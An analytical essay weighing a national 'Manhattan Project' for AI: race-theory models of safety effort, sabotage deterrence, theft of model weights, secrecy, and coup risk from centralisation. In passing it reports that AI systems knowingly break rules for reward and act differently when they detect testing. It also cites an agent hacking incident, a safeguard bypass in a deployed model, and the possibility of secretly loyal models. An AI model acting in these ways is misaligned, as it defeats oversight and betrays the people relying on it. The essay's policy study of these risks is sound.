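Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She accepts that both technologies can give one person an alarming amount of power, since an American president can order a nuclear attack alone and a few chief executives can decide to release models that might eventually harm millions of people. But unlike a launched bomb, a released model does its harm later, through whoever chooses to misuse it. She wants the government to have more time to deal with such threats than a race would allow.

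Chessen and Martell object to the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" that wins a contest simply by existing. The Commission's definition of AGI also lacks the clear test of success that the bomb had. It first describes systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, then says they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a much higher standard. A programme would have trouble writing contracts without choosing between the two standards.

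The analogy also depends on there being a rival, though by June 1942 Hitler had decided against a crash programme to build the bomb (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). China's AI companies are close behind the American ones, but private money paid for most of their progress, and their position doesn't show that Beijing is running a secret project that only an American one could beat.

Defenders can answer much of this. The Manhattan Project was largely a construction programme, and private contractors built and ran its plants, so it resembles a modern data centre boom more than the popular image of physicists in the desert suggests. Aschenbrenner's joint venture would similarly keep private companies involved, and he expects them to sell civilian AI later, just as Boeing used its work on bombers to develop the 707. *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project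 Lessons* (The National Interest, 2025) argues more modestly that the project succeeded through talent and steady research funding, and that China has learned this better than the United States.

The best argument for a national AI project is about control and security more than speed. Supporters argue that if AI becomes a decisive weapon, elected governments should control it, as they control nuclear weapons, and that companies can't protect it from a determined foreign intelligence service. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. The threat of espionage is a serious reason for the government to help guard data centres and vet staff, but a weaker reason to merge the companies. The Manhattan Project had all the secrecy its leaders wanted, and one of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs, still gave the Soviet Union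 the design of the plutonium bomb.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project fails on speed because private companies already fund AI. No company was trying to build an atomic bomb in 1942, so there would have been no programme without government money. Four American companies are now spending a share of GDP six times the Manhattan Project's at its peak, mostly on AI.

That could change if investors lost patience. Chang reports that they are already watching for returns on this spending, although the companies had not cut back much by the end of October. If private funding collapsed, a government that took over the laboratories might continue research that would otherwise stop, and it could then claim to have sped AI up by years. Schneier and Sanders are preparing for this situation, but they would limit the size of training runs, cut researchers' pay to civil service levels and give up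 AGI as a goal. Even under their plan, the most capable models would probably arrive later than they would in today's market.

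## Risks of accelerating AI through defence institutions

Many researchers think that AI's early arrival could be dangerous in itself. By contrast, getting the microchip a few years early did little identifiable harm. Even the scientists who raised concerns about the atomic bomb mostly objected to using it without warning and to the arms race that would follow, rather than to how early it arrived.

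One concern is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers reward a model for behaviour they like, but this tells them little about why the model behaves that way, and it may act differently in situations it never met in training. People can usually correct a chatbot's mistakes but might not be able to correct a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, though many researchers disagree.

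Speeding up AI increases the risk of losing control of it only if AI's abilities are brought forward by more than the methods for controlling them. Suppose AI would become hard to control in 2031 and researchers would learn how to control it in 2032. A programme that brought AI forward by a year without speeding up safety research would lengthen the dangerous period from one year to two.

Supporters of racing reply that safety research would speed up too. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects racing but fairly presents their argument that researchers learn more from studying capable models than weak ones, and that capable models can do some of the research themselves. Faster AI could also bring cures and economic growth sooner. The argument is partly right, but it depends on developers using their new models for safety work. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing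 power it had secured to a team working on alignment, reportedly broke the promise, and disbanded the team in 2024. Laws and treaties also take time to negotiate, however good the models are.

At present levels of private spending, a national project would probably bring AI forward by months at most, so the extra speed itself would do limited harm. The larger risks come from how defence institutions might affect competition, openness and control.

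### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to develop the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety effort s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

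A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, 0.8 and 0.5, so the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − 0.3, which is then the most it can expect to gain. By letting the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The rival therefore holds back as long as

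s − 0.3 ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ 0.3 ÷ e.

The leader takes as much care as it can without tempting the rival to overtake, so its safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, halving the enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.3 to 0.6 and cuts the risk of disaster from 70% to 40%.

| Size of the lead | Risk of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Risk of disaster, enmity 1 |
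|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

These percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, which is too pessimistic if customers want reliable products. But it does show that the lead and the enmity are the factors to watch when a defence ministry joins the race. Government help might increase both. Enmity could rise because a country that comes second to a military programme may fear for its survival, whereas a company that comes second loses money. If a military project raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.5 but doubled the enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk would rise from 40% to 50%.

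*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries, and allows that losing control of AI could be much worse than losing the race. In its model, each country either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The pressure to race is strongest when the two are nearly level. If a catastrophe looks bad enough, both prefer to pause. If it looks less severe but still serious, the leading country may pause while the other keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

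A stripped-down version shows where governments might change their minds. Suppose a country is sure to win if it races alone, and values a safe victory at 1 and a mutual pause at 0.5. If a catastrophe costs C, racing beats the mutual pause only while

0.85 − 0.15C > 0.5, or C < 2.3.

A government that thinks a catastrophe would be three times as bad as victory would be good should prefer the pause if it trusts its rival to pause too. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Much of the disagreement about racing therefore concerns how likely and how bad a loss of control would be. The 15% figure is a rough reading of surveys that vary widely, and two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence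 for now.

### If governments race

The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, responded within days to the US-China commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) calls the proposal a "suicide race" that would leave no time to solve the problem of control. He argues that an AI better than people at everything would also be better at AI research, so it could improve itself faster than anyone could learn to control it. He doesn't object to military AI as such, and wants the United States to build specialised tools for defence. The survey doesn't support the scientific consensus he claims, but his argument doesn't depend on one, since a 10% chance of losing control would be reason enough to avoid a race.

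Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that rivals would stop such a project before it finished. They expect a country that fears another's superintelligence to begin by spying, then to use insiders or hackers to secretly sabotage training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centres' cooling and power systems, and finally fire missiles at the data centres themselves. Satellites could easily spot a secret compound in the desert, and building it underground would take three to five times as long. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They believe that it already exists and could keep the peace if both sides understood it.

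If they are right, a national project could lose more time to sabotage than it gains from government money. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the standoff would be stable only if each side could see what the other was building and disable it. Neither condition clearly holds. Nobody can measure a secret model's abilities from outside the way satellites can count missile silos. The precedents for sabotage include Allied attacks on Germany's wartime nuclear programme and American cyberattacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea, but North Korea still built a bomb.

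Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China or the United States would bomb a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks like ordinary computing, especially while many politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself, or during a crisis over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips. Missile strikes seem unlikely, but covert sabotage seems quite likely and could wipe out a gain of a few months.

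### Would a clear lead buy time?

Aschenbrenner and others answer that a country with a large lead has room to slow down when it matters. The race model supports them, because in it a leader takes full precautions when its lead is as large as the enmity. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, likewise accepts that if pooling computers put the United States further ahead, the country could pause for longer once AI reached human level.

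It would be hard to get such a lead and then use it. China is only months behind, and might well respond to an American national project with one of its own. The reply also conflicts with the sabotage argument, because a rival has most reason to attack when it is falling far behind. Forethought points out that a government that had spent billions on beating China would find it politically hard to stop when it was close to succeeding.

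Theft could also erase an American lead overnight. *America's Superintelligence Project*, which otherwise favours moving fast, says that until the companies are secure "there is no lead for us to lose". Wanting a lead is therefore a better reason to prevent theft than to speed up American research.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The security case is based on more than 100 interviews that Jeremie and Edouard Harris conducted with people from AI companies, intelligence agencies, the special forces and the data centre industry. Company insiders told them that foreign governments were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. A thief who has the weights can run a copy of the model. At one company, researchers joked that they worked for "the leading Chinese AI lab". American data centres also depend on Chinese-made components that could hide surveillance or sabotage devices.

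The investigators describe one way a race could end. China watches an American company come close to superintelligence, steals what it needs, quietly sabotages the original and gives the copy to its own companies. American acceleration would then have sped up China just as much. Most of the sources are anonymous and parts of the text are blacked out, so outsiders can't check the details. The thefts insiders described date from early 2024 or before, and most companies have improved their security somewhat since then. But it would be surprising if foreign spies had ignored such valuable targets.

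Secrecy also has drawbacks. The ARPANET's builders credited its success partly to the lack of secrecy, and secrecy may help explain why studies find little lasting economic gain from defence research. With AI, secrecy also means fewer people look for faults. In June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 after learning of a way round its safeguards. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Amazon, one of Anthropic's cloud providers, reportedly raised the alarm. Only people with clearances could look for a similar fault in a classified model, and they might not be free to warn anyone else.

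Secrecy between rivals could in principle make a race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average risk is 50% in that case, against 67% when every team knows all the capabilities.

But a government project would know a good deal about its own progress. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is also 67%, so hiding it from the rival does not reduce the risk. At an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56% when teams hide their capabilities and 42% when they reveal them. Secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that any agreement to slow down would need.

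A government can guard some parts of AI development and leave others open. For example, it could require companies to protect their model weights like military secrets while still letting outsiders test the models and publishing safety research. It could also provide some of that protection itself, without merging the companies or moving them into the Pentagon.

### One project under one chain of command

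A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. If AI could do enough of their work, a small group controlling it would need far fewer people to cooperate. Forethought argues that merging Western AI development into one project would make a coup easier. No competitor would have equally powerful systems or the expertise to expose abuses. The project could keep its best models to itself, since competition wouldn't force it to sell them. Someone inside could also train a secretly loyal model, which would appear to serve the institution but obey one person during a coup.

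A single project would end the race between Western companies and leave fewer security systems to defend. But it would be a more tempting target, and a very large project would employ more people whom spies could recruit. The government could limit the concentration of power by letting many companies sell access to the project's models, or by restricting the project's legal powers. However, a later government could cancel these policies, whereas competitors constrain one another even if nobody plans it. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it concentrates power.

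*America's Superintelligence Project* recognises the problem and proposes safeguards modelled on the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group can use superintelligence unchecked. This is an odd model, because the American president has sole power to order a nuclear attack. Gibbons notes that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree, and that most Americans are uncomfortable with their own system. Requiring Congress or the courts to approve certain uses of superintelligence would be a better safeguard, though approval would be hard to get during a war.

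Defenders of state control reply that power over AI is already concentrated among people nobody elected. Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, calls the concentration of wealth and control among "tech oligarchs" the most urgent risk from AI. Schneier and Sanders expect Congress to supervise publicly owned laboratories more strictly than investors do now. They have a point, since voters can't remove a chief executive who releases a dangerous model.

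But voters couldn't judge much of a defence project, because it would be secret. Governments also have armies and police, which AI companies lack. At present, the government can act against a company that misuses its AI, and the company's executives, engineers and lawyers can resist misuse by the government, as the Pentagon found with Anthropic. A merger would weaken both checks. Several readers who commented on Schneier and Sanders's essay said they wouldn't trust the present administration, or in one case any government, with the companies. An open, civilian public laboratory that competed with private ones would avoid most of this problem, but it would be very different from a Manhattan Project.

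### Models that follow military requirements

The Pentagon has asked for models that rarely refuse requests, and its contracts now allow any lawful use. When models refuse less often, safety depends more on the law and on whether models do what their users intend. Refusals do not solve misalignment, however, since a model with the wrong goals could refuse orders it should follow.

Nobody can yet guarantee that AI systems will behave as intended. Rendall and colleagues write that these systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. They cite two investigations, one published by OpenAI and one by the testing organisation METR, of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Citing OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, they add that leading models can often tell when someone is testing them. They say models sometimes change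 their behaviour as a result.

Testing is a military buyer's main method of checking a model, and it is less reliable if the model, unlike a missile, behaves better when it recognises a test. A good result may then not predict what the model will do in combat, where the data are unfamiliar and an enemy is trying to trick it. Officers under pressure may also rely on the model more than they should. Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that an AI programmed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

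Armed forces want reliable AI because a weapon that ignores orders is useless or dangerous. They have also long tested dangerous equipment, and several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge of launch decisions. These incentives are weakest when a country fears that it is losing. The Soviet Union built its "dead hand" system to automate part of a nuclear response, and a weaker power might again prefer an unreliable machine to the risk of being unable to respond. Competition could also weaken these incentives in peacetime, if a rival's adoption of a model leads a ministry to buy one before its testers are satisfied.

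### State control as a safety measure

Some people want the government to take charge of AI development because they worry about safety. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposed requiring the leading companies to enter a joint venture, probably under the Department of Energy. Low-risk work would continue as before. Companies building somewhat more powerful models would have to disclose their plans and accept outside audits. The riskiest training runs would take place only in government data centres with no connection to the internet, where researchers could also train models to misbehave in order to study how they fail.

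The plan relied on the government outspending the market, so that it would encounter dangerous AI abilities years before companies did. This looked possible in 2023. The Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's money, 120 times the highest estimate for training GPT-4. The four biggest technology companies now spend $24 billion in about 12 days. A government could still study dangerous models in secure data centres, but it would struggle to stay years ahead.

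Reducing the number of competitors is a stronger part of the case. In the version of the race model where no team knows anyone's capability and enmity is 1, the risk of disaster is 80% with five teams and 50% with two. Merging the American companies might therefore help even though China would remain a rival, unless the merger alarmed China enough to make it race harder. A merger would also end some useful competition, since companies look for faults in one another's models, and they publish safety research partly to seem more responsible than their rivals.

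The best argument for a larger state role is that somebody needs the legal authority to stop a dangerous project. When the US government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic maintained that the fault was limited and didn't justify broad restrictions. The Cairo Review describes officials, intelligence agencies, the company and its cloud provider improvising a decision because nobody had settled who should make it. An executive order issued around the same time gives the government 30 days to examine new models before release, but only if companies volunteer. Clear rules would also reassure foreign customers, who may otherwise turn to Chinese open-weight models that the US government can't switch off. Rules about release alone would not be enough, because a company can use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it.

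These risks can arise even if the government does not own the companies. An agency trying to develop AI before its rivals is also badly placed to halt development. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought the two jobs conflicted. A defence department that both built AI and judged its safety would have the same conflict.

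But military projects can take extreme risks seriously. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million. They tested the bomb only after calculating that the risk was below this limit. The 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues assign to racing is 50,000 times higher than Compton's limit. Compton's colleagues could calculate their risk from known physics, but no such calculation exists for AI.

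### How much depends on the pace of progress

The arguments about racing and sabotage depend most on how fast AI advances. If AI systems take over most AI research and progress becomes explosive, a lead of a few months could turn into lasting dominance. Rivals would then have much more reason to cut corners or attack, and a few months of caution would be worth far more. If progress is gradual, the country in second place can catch up, and both sides have time to notice mistakes.

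The danger of a coup depends more on what AI can do than on how quickly it gains those abilities, but slow progress would give legislatures longer to prepare. If the race is close to a decisive finish, the benefit of ending domestic competition might justify concentrating so much power by merging the companies. Otherwise, the government would take on the danger of a coup for a small gain in safety.

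Stolen weights, missing outside tests, unreliable military models and confusion over who can halt a release already exist, and they are problems at any speed of progress. Someone who thinks superintelligence is fifty years away still has good reasons to want better security, independent testing and a clear legal power to stop a dangerous model. Rapid progress makes these measures more urgent, because a government that starts writing the rules during a crisis will probably finish too late.
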